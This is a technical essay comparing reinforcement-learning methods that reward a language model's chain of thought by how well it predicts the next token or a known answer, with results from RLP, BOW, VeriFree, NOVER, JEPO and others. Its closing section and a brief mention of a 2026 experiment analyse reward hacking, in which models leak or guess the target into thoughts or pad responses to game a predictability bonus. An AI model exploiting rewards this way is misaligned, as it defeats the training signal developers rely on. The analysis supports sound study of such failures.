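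Dong and colleagues also report that the trained model used "hypothesis" patterns 161.8% more than the starting model did when solving problems. But they measured this by counting phrases such as "probably" and "something like", which anyone guessing the next word would use. In a more informative example of its reasoning, the model identifies the topic as calculating the magnitude of a vector, lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as possible continuations of "we can go over some", and then considers whether the next token begins with a space. This reasoning is partly about the subject of the text and partly just about its formatting.

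The training also raised accuracy on a set of maths and other checkable problems from 51.2% to 56.3%, and a short round of ordinary reinforcement learning then raised it to 58.3%. The test had only 200 questions, so the first gain amounts to about ten questions. When Dong and colleagues instead continued ordinary next-token training on the same texts, accuracy fell to 10.7%. The starting model had already learned to write long chains of thought, and training it on finished solutions probably damaged that habit, so I would not take the drop as evidence against ordinary pretraining.

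Morris objected to the name Reinforcement Pre-Training, calling the work fine-tuning of a single model on a small maths dataset. Morris was wrong to describe the data as multiple-choice questions, but the main criticism holds, because the method began with a model that had finished pretraining and could already reason. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this and list a standard base model and general web text as things still to try. Morris concluded only that this experiment was too narrow to test the idea.

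### RLP and the value of a thought

NVIDIA's method, RLP, is closer to Morris's proposal. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, started mainly from base models and replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a change in log probability:

reward = log (probability of the real token with the thought) − log (probability of the same token without it)

The model supplies the first probability, and a copy of it that writes no thoughts supplies the second. After each training step, the copy's weights move 0.1% of the way towards the current model's. Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose this slow update because a copy that never changed would become an outdated comparison, while one that always matched the current model would push the reward towards zero.

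In an example on NVIDIA's *RLP* page, the text describes how plants, algae and bacteria make food. The model writes a thought saying that this process relies on energy from the sun, so the next token is probably "sunlight". If the copy gave "sunlight" a probability of 0.2 and the model gave it 0.5 after the thought, the reward would be ln 0.5 − ln 0.2, or about 0.92. A thought that lowered the probability to 0.1 would earn −0.69. The model doesn't have to name the token to earn a reward, so a thought that raises a rare word's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 earns 1.61.

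Averaged over the tokens that could come next, the reward equals the copy's expected log loss minus the model's expected log loss after the thought. Take again the context in which token A follows 60% of the time and token B 40%, and suppose the copy gives each a probability of 0.5. The copy's expected loss is 0.693 and the lowest possible is 0.673, so the average reward for a thought can't exceed 0.020. A thought that makes the model 90% sure of A raises the expected loss to 0.984, for an average reward of −0.291. An exact-match reward would favour that thought, because it makes the model name A more often.

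The model writes 16 thoughts at a position, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Training can therefore reinforce a thought that made the prediction worse. In an example from Hatamizadeh and colleagues, four thoughts receive rewards of −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3. The average is −0.55, so the last two become more likely, even though the model would have predicted better without any of them. They defend this by arguing that shifting toward less bad thoughts still raises the expected reward, and that those thoughts may later become useful.

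Subtracting the average also cancels out the copy's probability, because that probability is the same for all 16 thoughts. The reward measures whether thinking helped, but the choice between thoughts depends only on how well the model predicts after each one. In this respect, RLP is more like Quiet-STaR than its formula suggests.

Unlike Quiet-STaR, which keeps an ordinary prediction loss alongside the reward, RLP changes the weights only to make thoughts more or less likely, so the text affects the model only through the rewards.

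### What RLP achieved

Hatamizadeh and colleagues first applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B, a small base model, using a billion tokens of academic papers, textbooks and web data. They rewarded thoughts before only one randomly chosen token in each document, because thinking before every token would take too much compute. For comparison, they continued ordinary pretraining on the same tokens. They then gave all the models the same further training on worked examples and checkable maths problems. The table shows average scores before that further training, except in the last column, which shows them after it.

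| Model | Maths | Science | Overall | Overall after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.35 | 34.50 | 30.32 | 39.34 |
| Continued pretraining | 30.77 | 32.01 | 30.85 | 39.90 |
| RLP | 31.74 | 39.68 | 36.03 | 42.51 |

RLP's overall lead over continued pretraining is 5.2 points, but the lead in maths is only about 1 point. Almost all of it comes from the science tests, which also cover general knowledge. The overall score counts these tests twice, once with a single answer per question and once averaged over several sampled answers. About a third of the science lead arose because continued pretraining made the model worse than it had been at the start. (The maths averages seem to divide the total of five scores by six. Correcting this raises them all but barely changes the overall lead.)

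In a larger test, Hatamizadeh and colleagues took a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 that had trained on 19.8 trillion tokens and gave it 250 million tokens of RLP. Its overall average was 61.32, against 42.81 for the version that had continued ordinary pretraining to 20 trillion tokens. After identical further training, the averages were 68.09 with RLP and 65.31 without it.

RLP's lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 with further training, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the gains "compound". When they sampled several answers to each science question, the model without RLP scored higher, 66.86 to 64.83. Much of what the 12-billion-parameter model gained from RLP seems to be a tendency to reason before answering, which the usual further training also teaches later. On GPQA, a hard science test with four options per question, the starting model scored 25.25%, about what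 guessing would give. It scored 39.90% after RLP, but the usual further training brought it to 41.41% without RLP.

Extra computation doesn't explain the remaining advantage. In another experiment on the small Qwen model, RLP on 170 million tokens took as much computation as ordinary training on 6 billion. Using the same kind of reasoning data, RLP averaged 43.36 and ordinary training averaged 38.04.

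The length of the thoughts mattered more than anything else Hatamizadeh and colleagues varied. With thoughts limited to 64 tokens, RLP lowered the small model's average from 34.03 to 11.50. RLP raised it to 42.17 when the limit was 2,048 tokens, and doubling that limit added almost nothing. The source of the text mattered much less, with averages between 41 and 44 for maths problems, academic papers, textbooks and web data. I would expect larger differences if the model had mainly been learning facts from the text. The results fit better with Morris's view that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that a model already has.

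Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model with their own version of Reinforcement Pre-Training. With the same computation and number of rewarded tokens, the model averaged 35.68, against 42.86 with RLP. On a maths dataset, where Reinforcement Pre-Training could reward more tokens than RLP, the gap was only 1.7 points. These results favour the log-probability reward, at least for small base models. But Dong and colleagues started from a larger model that could already reason. A weak model seldom guesses a hard token exactly, so it has few successes to learn from.

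### A judge that sees only the reasoning

In all of these methods, the model sees both the text and its thought when it predicts, so the thought may contain very little of the reasoning behind the prediction. *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having a second model, the judge, make the prediction from the thought without seeing the text. Anything in the text that helps predict the next word has to pass through the thought, which is the "bottleneck" in the method's full name, Bottlenecked Next Word Exploration.

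One of their examples is "I like fruits a lot, so for lunch, I ate two", where the next word is "pears". The model writes that the next word is probably a fairly large fruit that people eat in pairs. From this description alone, the judge gives "apple", "pear" and "banana" a probability of 0.2 each, so the thought earns a reward of 0.2. The judge's weights stay fixed during training, so the judge can't adapt to the model's way of writing.

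BOW rewards the probability itself rather than its logarithm, so it has the same weakness as exact match. In the A/B example, the thought that earns the most reward would name A and ignore B. To counter this, Shen and colleagues add a small penalty when the judge's probabilities after reading the thought differ from its probabilities after reading the text itself.

Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were trained on 178 short murder mysteries, using about 45,000 words that seemed to require reasoning to predict. In the version without a judge, the model itself predicted the next word and earned a reward of 1 if it was right, much as in Reinforcement Pre-Training. The table gives the average score over ten tests of reasoning and knowledge.

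| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 67.1 |
| Exact match, no judge | 66.4 | 61.5 |
| BOW | 70.8 | 67.4 |

BOW did clearly better with the judge than with exact match, but it barely improved on the untrained models. How the words were selected hardly mattered, since the Qwen model still averaged 70.6 with randomly chosen words.

In a study with human readers, the penalty made BOW's thoughts worse at describing the word the readers expected. Shen and colleagues showed people anonymous thoughts from four versions of the Qwen model and asked them to pick the best, with ties allowed. The readers chose BOW's thoughts for depth of reasoning in 83% of cases, against 25% for the exact-match version, but chose them as the best description of the expected word in only 41%. Without the penalty, BOW's thoughts were chosen in 52% of cases for depth and 81% for description.

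For example, given "The thunderstorm was getting closer, so I rolled up the", BOW's thought mentions windows and tents but ends by predicting something related to weather, outdoor activities or the speaker's surroundings. That description is hard to fault, but it doesn't help much in predicting "window".

The result also depends on the judge. Shen and colleagues tested a thought about a thirsty marathon runner that listed water, sports drinks, juice and electrolyte solution. A Llama judge spread some probability over all of them, but a Qwen judge gave "water" a probability of 0.9995. With the Qwen judge, a thought that described the alternatives well would have earned almost no reward if the real next word had been one of the other drinks.

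### From single tokens to longer passages

Several later methods reward predictions of a longer continuation, which makes the reward less sensitive to the choice of a single word. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues at Tencent (2025) had models reason about the next sentence and predict it. Another language model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction has the same meaning as the text that follows. At first they compared the prediction with only one sentence, but this was too strict because models often predicted several. They now accept a prediction that matches the beginning of a longer passage.

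Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA and from 20.6% to 27.2% on a 2024 maths competition. As with RLP, the lead shrank after ordinary reinforcement learning. The model that had first learned to predict sentences then scored 29.9% on the same competition, compared with 27.6% for the model without that training.

Rewarding meaning avoids penalising a model for writing "big" where the text has "large", but it replaces a simple comparison with a model's judgment. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) does not use a separate judge. It favours positions where the model is uncertain, lets the model write several tokens, and measures how similar the model's internal activity is on its own continuation and on the real one. Like a judge's score, this measure can be high even when the continuation differs from the text.

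In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) no longer treat the original text as the right answer, because web pages can be false, unsafe or badly written. In their method, a stronger model compares the original continuation with a rewritten one and with the trained model's own attempts, and rewards the best. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way improved by 36.2% on factuality and 18.5% on safety relative to ordinary pretraining. This reward no longer measures prediction accuracy. It can teach a model to write better than its data, which prediction can't, but any mistakes in the stronger model's judgments become part of the reward.

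Other work keeps the prediction task but changes the form of the thoughts. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies the idea to models that reason without writing anything, by passing their internal state through the same layers several times. *REER-PT* (2026) adds written thoughts to the training text before pretraining, so that ordinary next-token training can use them. It chooses the thoughts by how much they lower the perplexity of the text that follows.

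### The cost of a rewarded token

The largest model in the RLP experiments had 14 billion parameters, and its average score rose from 60.66 to 65.00. Compute is one obstacle to scaling up further. The 170-million-token runs on the small Qwen model lasted 200 steps, each with 512 documents and one rewarded token per document, for a total of about 100,000 rewarded tokens. Each run used as much compute as ordinary training on 6 billion tokens, so each rewarded token took about as much compute as 60,000 ordinary ones.

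At that rate, a developer who pretrained a model on 15 trillion tokens and then used a tenth as much computation again on RLP could reward about 25 million tokens, fewer than two in every million. Morris's plan to learn reasoning from the whole web would need either thoughts that take much less computation or a very good way of choosing where to think.

It is also unclear how much training on more text would help. Dong and colleagues found that prediction accuracy kept rising up to 1,200 steps, the longest run they tested, and Li and colleagues report steady gains with more training. But the small Qwen model averaged 40.90 after RLP on a billion tokens of mixed pretraining text, slightly less than the 41.62 to 42.13 it reached with 170 million tokens from a single source. If a short run brings out most of the benefit, the compute required matters less, but so does the large supply of text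 on the web.

NVIDIA's researchers present RLP as an addition to ordinary pretraining. Bryan Catanzaro, one of RLP's developers, says in VentureBeat's *Nvidia researchers boost LLMs reasoning skills by getting them to think* that next-token prediction teaches a model "what the world looks like" and that methods like RLP can teach it how to think about what it sees.

Little public evidence shows whether any developer uses such rewards at frontier scale. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* guide describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and human feedback for the company's flagship model. But the guide covers only training after pretraining, so it doesn't show whether NVIDIA used RLP at an earlier stage.

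## Rewarding reasoning by the likelihood of a known answer

Most tokens on a web page are too easy or too unpredictable for reasoning to improve the prediction much. Questions with known answers are a better source of useful reasoning, because a good question can't be answered well without it. In 2025 several groups began to reward a chain of thought by how probable it makes the reference answer, which is the answer supplied with the training data.

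In the birdseed problem, the reference answer is 90. The model writes its reasoning, then a program puts "90" where the model's own answer would go and measures the probability the model gives it. That probability might be 0.95 after "31 + 31 + 28 = 90", and 0.05 after reasoning with the wrong number of days in February. Training makes the first line of reasoning more likely. The calculation takes little compute because the answer already exists, so the model doesn't have to write it token by token.

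A model can assign a probability to an essay or a proof, which no simple program can check, so the developer doesn't need a checking program or a second model as a judge. For an answer like "90", a simple check could work just as well.

However, the scored text has to come from outside the model. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* describes a 2026 experiment in which a model earned a bonus when its own responses were easy to predict. The responses became repetitive, their average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. When the reward is based on a fixed reference answer instead, the model can't raise it by writing a more predictable answer.

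### From probability to reward

The probability p of the whole reference answer after a thought is the product of the probabilities of the answer's T tokens.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriFree, a method that uses p itself as the reward. If only one string counts as correct, p equals the average reward from an exact-match check, because a model that gives "90" a probability of 0.8 will write it eight times in ten. The check scores a sampled answer as 1 or 0, while VeriFree computes the average directly, so its training signal is less noisy.

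VeriFree also trains the model to write the reference answer, weighting this training by p, the probability the model gives that answer after its reasoning. Methods that reward log p usually apply this training at full weight whatever the reasoning, which Zhou and colleagues suspect is harmful. If the right answer is 6 but the reasoning arrives at 7 apples, full-weight training teaches the model to write 6 anyway. VeriFree gives this example almost no weight because p is low.

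Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 59.8% to 67.2%. It reached 65.9% when a separate verifier model graded its answers during training. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored about the same with the two methods, at 46.9% and 47.0%.

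*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the product of the token probabilities with their mean, because a single unlikely token can change the product severalfold. It also subtracts the score the answer gets without reasoning and sets negative results to zero, so reasoning is rewarded only if it raises the answer's score.

Two other methods use perplexity to compute the reward. *NOVER* (2025) ranks the thoughts written for a question by the perplexity of the reference answer after each one. Depending on the task, either only the best thought gets a reward of 1, or the rewards fall in equal steps from 1 down the ranking. Before ranking, NOVER divides the answer's log loss per token by 1 + log L, where L is the length of the thought in tokens, so the longer of two equally helpful thoughts ranks higher. With a log loss of 2 nats, for example, the corrected perplexity is 1.83 after a 10-token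 thought and 1.43 after a 100-token one. NOVER also gives a separate bonus to thoughts that are shorter than others and have lower corrected perplexity.

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) introduces VR-CLI, in which the reward is the percentage by which a thought lowers perplexity compared with no thought.

The table applies these measures to an example from Yu and colleagues. The reference answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after thought A and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after thought B.

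| Measure | Formula | Thought A | Thought B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | p | 0.006 | 0.032 |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | sum of token probabilities / T | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Log probability | log p | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Average log probability | (log p) / T | −1.69 | −1.15 |
| Perplexity (NOVER, VR-CLI) | exp(−(log p) / T) | 5.41 | 3.17 |

Thought B makes the answer five times as probable, but the mean barely changes. Yu and colleagues consider this stability an advantage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside maths and report an average of 53.6 on seven tests, compared with 52.6 for a rule-based check and 49.4 for their own run of VeriFree. Without averaging over tokens, the score on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, dropped from 55.4 to 33.5. Their answers were not limited to seven tokens, and the product is far less stable for longer answers.

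They also had people label responses to 100 questions as right or wrong. On the general questions, a rule-based check scored 0.61 at ranking right responses above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, and a trained verifier model scored 0.69. The mean token probability did better than the verifier on both general and maths questions, even when it came from a model with half a billion parameters.

### What the logarithm changes

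Rewarding a thought by the probability of the known answer gives almost no signal when the answer is long. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.8, a six-token answer has a probability of 0.26, but a 200-token proof has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. A better thought that raises each token's probability to 0.85 makes the proof 180,000 times as probable, but the proof's probability is still below 10⁻¹⁴. Training weights each thought by its reward minus the average reward, and here both are practically zero, so the model learns almost nothing. If the reward is the log probability instead, the better thought raises it by 12.1, which is a strong signal.

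The logarithm also changes which style of reasoning gets the higher reward. Suppose a bold style leads to a p of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, while a cautious style always leads to 0.4. The bold style gets the higher reward when the reward is p, because its average is 0.5. But its average log p is −1.20, the same as for a constant p of 0.30, so the cautious style gets the higher reward when the reward is log p. This is useful if the developer needs the model's probabilities to be trustworthy, since the bold style is sometimes nearly certain of a wrong answer, but it is a drawback if the developer only wants as many right answers as possible.

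JEPO, a method by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, softens this penalty. It averages p over several thoughts for the same question and takes the logarithm afterwards, so one bad thought among good ones costs little. For each thought, JEPO then subtracts the same quantity computed from the other thoughts. With one thought at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the training weights are:

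| Reward | Thought with p = 0.9 | Thought with p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| Log probability | +2.20 | −2.20 |
| JEPO | +1.61 | −0.59 |

As the number of thoughts grows, JEPO's reward approaches the log of the total probability that the model reaches the reference answer by any route. The average of the logs for individual thoughts cannot exceed this value, by Jensen's inequality, which gives the method part of its name. On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, Tang and colleagues found that JEPO did about as well on held-out questions as training with a reward from algebra software that checks the answer.

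NOVER ranks the thoughts for each question, so it doesn't matter whether they are scored by p, log p or perplexity. All three give the same order, apart from the length correction. The drawback is that a slightly better thought gets as much extra reward as a far better one.

### Meta's comparison on short answers

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested most of these rewards side by side at Meta. They trained the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, both already tuned to follow instructions. Two datasets had short maths answers that a program can check: MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000. They compared the likelihood rewards with a binary reward for an exact match and with supervised fine-tuning, here training on the reference answers with ordinary log loss and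 no chain of thought.

The next table gives the percentage of right answers when the model always picks its most probable token. The models wrote 32 thoughts per question in training.

| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.13 | 21.19 | 10.05 | 14.02 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.43 | 18.32 | 9.88 | 11.52 |
| Binary reward | 42.74 | 55.85 | 28.55 | 38.30 |
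| Probability | 44.19 | 56.46 | 31.75 | 38.68 |
| Mean token probability | 43.95 | 57.41 | 30.75 | 39.20 |
| Log probability | 43.30 | 56.84 | 32.40 | 37.92 |
| Average log probability | 43.66 | 56.11 | 32.20 | 38.12 |

All the rewards worked, with small differences between them. The likelihood rewards beat the binary reward everywhere, except that the two log rewards fell short of it with Qwen on DeepScaleR by a margin well within the noise. The methods differ much more clearly in the perplexity of the reference answers.

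| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.29 | 8.92 | 137.25 | 13.12 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.63 | 1.99 | 2.74 | 2.14 |
| Binary reward | 13.87 | 8.25 | 16.89 | 34.85 |
| Probability | 7.14 | 5.85 | 10.28 | 15.28 |
| Mean token probability | 2.95 | 1.97 | 3.71 | 2.33 |
| Log probability | 2.21 | 1.55 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Average log probability | 2.25 | 1.64 | 2.32 | 2.02 |

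On DeepScaleR, training with the binary and plain probability rewards left Qwen worse at predicting the reference answers than it was before training. Under both rewards, giving the right answer a probability of 0.01 scores little better than giving it zero, while under log probability the difference is large. Part of the poor prediction comes from reasoning that commits too confidently to one answer. Averaging the reference answer's probability over 32 thoughts before computing perplexity lowers the perplexity of Llama trained on plain probability from 7.1 to about 3.7 on MATH, which is still worse than supervised fine-tuning.

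Log rewards do worse than the binary reward when the model samples its answer instead of picking the most probable one. On MATH, Llama's sampled answers were right 34.7% of the time after training on log probability and 41.4% after training on the binary reward. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, the figures were 25.8% and 38.6%. A model that keeps some probability on every plausible answer will sometimes sample a wrong one. This is the same trade-off as in the A/B example, where always naming A earned the most exact matches and the worst log loss.

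JEPO fell in between, as expected. In runs with four thoughts per question, its sampled answers were correct 3.5 to 6.2 percentage points more often than with log probability as the reward, but its perplexity was worse in all four combinations. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no strong difference when the model picked its most probable answer, and concluded that JEPO's extra complexity wasn't justified.

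A comparison on broader data suggests that log probability helps most outside maths and science. In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) trained the same model on the same mixed questions, once with a binary reward and once with log probability as the reward. The average score on maths and science tests was 31.48 with the binary reward and 31.49 with log probability. On general tests, it was 34.56 with the binary reward and 36.37 with log probability.

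Piao and Park's own method also gives more credit to reasoning tokens that become more probable when the model can see the answer. It raised the averages to 33.97 and 37.04, although more than half of its gain over log probability in maths and science came from one competition test. They warn that this signal may favour tokens that merely give the answer away.

### Long answers and the shrinking chain of thought

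Kwiatkowski and colleagues then used two datasets with answers that a program can't check, each with about 50,000 training examples. One has proofs from a maths collection, and the other, Alpaca, has general instructions with written responses. The researchers measured only the perplexity of the reference answers, so we can't tell from the results whether the models wrote better proofs.

| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
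|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 3.27 | 3.85 | 4.04 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 3.27 | 4.84 | 3.66 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 2.46 |
| Log probability | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| Average log probability | 3.06 | 2.78 | 2.57 | 2.44 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 2.78 | 2.57 | 2.45 |

Rewarding plain probability taught the models nothing about proofs, as the arithmetic above predicts. Rewarding log probability matched supervised fine-tuning almost exactly, because the models had stopped reasoning. Llama's reasoning on proofs shrank from 474 tokens to 9, of which about 5 were formatting, and Qwen's shrank from 226 to 5. On the short maths answers, log rewards also shortened the reasoning early in training, but it grew back.

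Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log probability is the only reward that performs well in every setting. The case against plain probability is clear, but the case against mean token probability is weaker, since it trailed log probability by at most 0.03 on long answers and beat it on sampled short ones. Its main weakness was that it produced higher perplexity than supervised fine-tuning in three of the four short-answer tests.

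The early shortening happened because reinforcement learning favoured short thoughts from the start. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had the starting models write 1,000 thoughts for each of 100 questions, and found that longer thoughts about a given question tended to make the right answer less probable. The starting model also predicted an answer better when it came directly after the question, with no thought in between. With plain probability, the correlation with length was absent, because differences between tiny values of p are themselves tiny.

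They tried three ways to stop the thoughts from getting shorter. First, they strengthened the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Second, they penalized thoughts for each token they fell short of a minimum length, set between 100 and 500 tokens. Both methods kept the thoughts long, but the reference answers became less probable. Third, they trained Llama to predict answers that follow a thought before starting the main training. Its thoughts about proofs then settled at around 100 to 200 tokens, but its perplexity still only matched that of supervised fine-tuning.

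Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest two reasons why longer reasoning didn't help. The first is that long thoughts may take longer to train, because it is harder to tell which of their many tokens helped. If so, the length penalty should have worked, and plain probability should have caused the same early dip on maths problems, but neither happened. The second is that a model can reason internally while it processes a long answer, whereas a short answer has too few tokens for that.

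I think the scoring itself also discourages long thoughts when the answer is a proof. The model predicts each line given all the earlier lines, so a plan adds little once the opening has revealed the method. The proof also contains most of its own reasoning. A short answer such as "90" contains none, so the model has to do that reasoning in its thought.

Tang and colleagues did beat supervised fine-tuning on proofs with JEPO, using Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, those runs were about ten times as long and used larger batches. Part of the improvement came from training directly on the reference proofs. When Tang and colleagues removed that training and kept only the reward for thoughts, the 70-billion-parameter model improved less and levelled off at a worse loss.

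### Essays, stories and social questions

NOVER reports gains on a wider range of tasks, measured by the answers the models wrote. The tasks cover general reasoning, story writing, social understanding and translation, and another language model graded the open-ended answers. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.31% after NOVER training, 38.87% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data and 31.09% with neither. The 3-billion-parameter version averaged 39.36% after NOVER training and 30.47% after fine-tuning.

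These are large gains from small datasets, most of which had about 2,000 examples or fewer. But the standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had much more training of other kinds, averaged 46.43% and was well ahead on stories. In the paper's experiments, simpler versions of the reward led models to produce garbled reasoning or almost none.

Supervised fine-tuning did better than NOVER on questions with a false premise in a test about conversations. One such question asks what a character thinks of a film when that character missed the discussion, and the right response is to say that the question can't be answered. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 29.73% after fine-tuning and 23.42% after NOVER. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already writes sometimes, and the base model hardly ever said this.

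Gurung and Lapata applied their reward to whole chapters of novels. They collected 30 books published in 2024 or later, so that the models were unlikely to have been trained on them, and used 1,004 chapters for training. A Qwen2.5 model reads a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasons and writes a detailed plan for that next chapter. A frozen copy of the model measures how much the plan lowers the perplexity of the real chapter.

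A plan earns a reward of 0 if it improves perplexity by less than 0.05%, 0.5 if the improvement is between 0.05% and 1%, 0.9 if it is between 1% and 2%, and 1 if it is 2% or more. Small improvements per token add up over a chapter. A 2% fall in perplexity over 3,000 tokens adds about 61 nats to the chapter's log probability, which makes the chapter more than 10²⁶ times as probable. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model's plans made the real chapter 0.06% harder to predict on average. After training, the frozen copy wrote new chapters from the plans, and human readers preferred them to the comparison models' chapters on almost every measure, most clearly in science fiction and fantasy.

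This is better evidence for likelihood rewards on long texts than Meta's perplexities, because people judged what the models wrote. It also shows a way to avoid the shrinking thoughts. The frozen copy can't learn to predict the chapter by itself, so the reward can rise only if the plans improve.

### One reference among many good answers

A reference answer is usually one of several good answers. If it is "8/5" and the model's reasoning leads it to write "1.6" with a probability of 0.9, VeriFree's reward can't exceed 0.1, although the reasoning is right. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a set of maths problems to test how much this matters, accuracy improved slightly. Tang and colleagues point out that a likelihood method would ideally add up the probabilities of all correct answers, but that listing them takes a lot of work and is often impossible.

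The likelihood of one reference answer can therefore fail to rise even when the model improves. Tang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a reward from algebra software, which accepts any equivalent form of the answer. The model's accuracy on new questions rose, but the probability it gave to the dataset's answers did not. However, the software could not check at least 40% of the training answers, and on test questions of that kind JEPO did slightly better than the software reward. Combining the two rewards worked well on both kinds of question.

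Proofs also differ in method, which is a deeper problem than notation. Suppose half the reference proofs use induction and half use contradiction. A thought that leaves the choice open gives each method a probability of 0.5, for an average log probability of −0.69. A thought that commits to induction gives it 0.95 and contradiction 0.05, for an average of −1.52. Log probability therefore penalises the model for committing to one method, although a reader needs only one valid proof. With plain probability, both thoughts average 0.5, but the model can't learn anything from that reward on answers this long. The log-probability penalty may be another reason why thoughts about proofs shrank.

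Novels have even more possible continuations. Gurung and Lapata give the model a synopsis, on average 7.4% as long as the chapter, so it doesn't have to guess the plot. Plans can still be vague, so *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) adds a penalty for plans that also make a random chapter from another book more probable. This discourages remarks that fit any novel, such as that the chapter is interesting, in favor of plans for particular scenes, which help predict only the right chapter.

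NOVER also includes an experiment that uses no reference story. The model writes a story in place of the chain of thought and an assessment of that story in place of the answer. It bases the assessment on a list of criteria, such as a clear structure and a positive tone. The 7-billion-parameter model's story-writing score rose from 50.79% with reference stories to 64.37% with criteria, and human readers preferred the new stories on every criterion.

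## How models exploit prediction rewards

A prediction reward uses a fixed target, but the thought the model writes before the target changes the target's probability. In some methods, the model that computes this probability also changes during training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raised the reward, whether or not it was good reasoning.

### What a thought can change

A fixed target still gives strong protection against gaming if the model writes its thought before seeing the target. In the context where token A comes next 60% of the time, the thought doesn't change that probability. Hatamizadeh and colleagues state in a proof about RLP that the thought and the next token are independent given the context. The earlier limits therefore still apply, with an expected log loss of at least 0.673 and an expected exact-match reward of at most 0.6.

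These limits don't hold if the model memorised the text in pretraining. It can then write the continuation into its thought, which adds information that the context doesn't contain. This could affect Reinforcement Pre-Training, because its competition problems come from public maths websites that the starting model may have trained on.

Real models also fall well short of the limits, so a thought can legitimately raise the reward without containing much reasoning. In one of RLP's examples, a news story about a school ornament competition breaks off at "The four winning classes will". The model generates a thought that the article is outlining the logistics of the contest, that the next sentence will probably add a detail such as what the classes receive, and that the tone should stay neutral. This reminder of the genre may well improve the prediction, but it doesn't work out what comes next.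 Hatamizadeh and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen thoughts and found them grammatical and relevant, which is evidence against gibberish but doesn't show that the reasoning in the thoughts is what helped.

### Guessing the target and leaking it

Dong and colleagues write that Quiet-STaR's reward "tends to be hacked by repeating the target token" in the thought, and they present exact matching as the remedy. They give no experiment to support this. The word "repeating" also suggests that the model has already seen the token. But Zelikman and colleagues let each Quiet-STaR thought draw only on the preceding text and its own earlier tokens, so the model has to guess the target to include it in a thought.

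Such a guess is a legitimate prediction. When the model wrote "to be the more difficult" before "trickiest for students", it was drafting the continuation, and a wrong draft would have reduced its reward. But Quiet-STaR weakens that penalty by ignoring negative rewards, which Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge may introduce some bias.

Suppose the next token is A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The model writes three thoughts, one that names A, one that names B, and one that names neither. After a thought that names a token, the model gives that token a probability of 0.99. After the thought that names neither, it gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. Each thought's reward is the log probability the model then gives the actual next token, minus the average of that log probability across the three thoughts.

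| Thought | Average reward | Average reward, ignoring negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Names A | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| Names B | −1.98 | 0.41 |
| Names neither | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The thought that leaves the question open does best when all rewards count, but if negative rewards are ignored, the overconfident guess does best because it is no longer penalized when B comes.

Two other parts of Quiet-STaR discourage overconfident guessing. The added network can give less weight to predictions made after a thought, and the ordinary log loss trains the model not to assign too much probability to its guesses. It isn't clear whether these outweigh the pressure toward overconfidence. In several runs the model's accuracy on test questions eventually seemed to decline, and Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the thoughts may have taken on a different role as training continued. Overconfident guessing could explain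 the decline, but so could many other things.

Exact matching makes the score independent of how much probability the model assigns to the target after its thought. It doesn't stop the model from naming the target, since that is the task. Dong and colleagues found that several other rewards, including some that used the model's probabilities, performed about as well.

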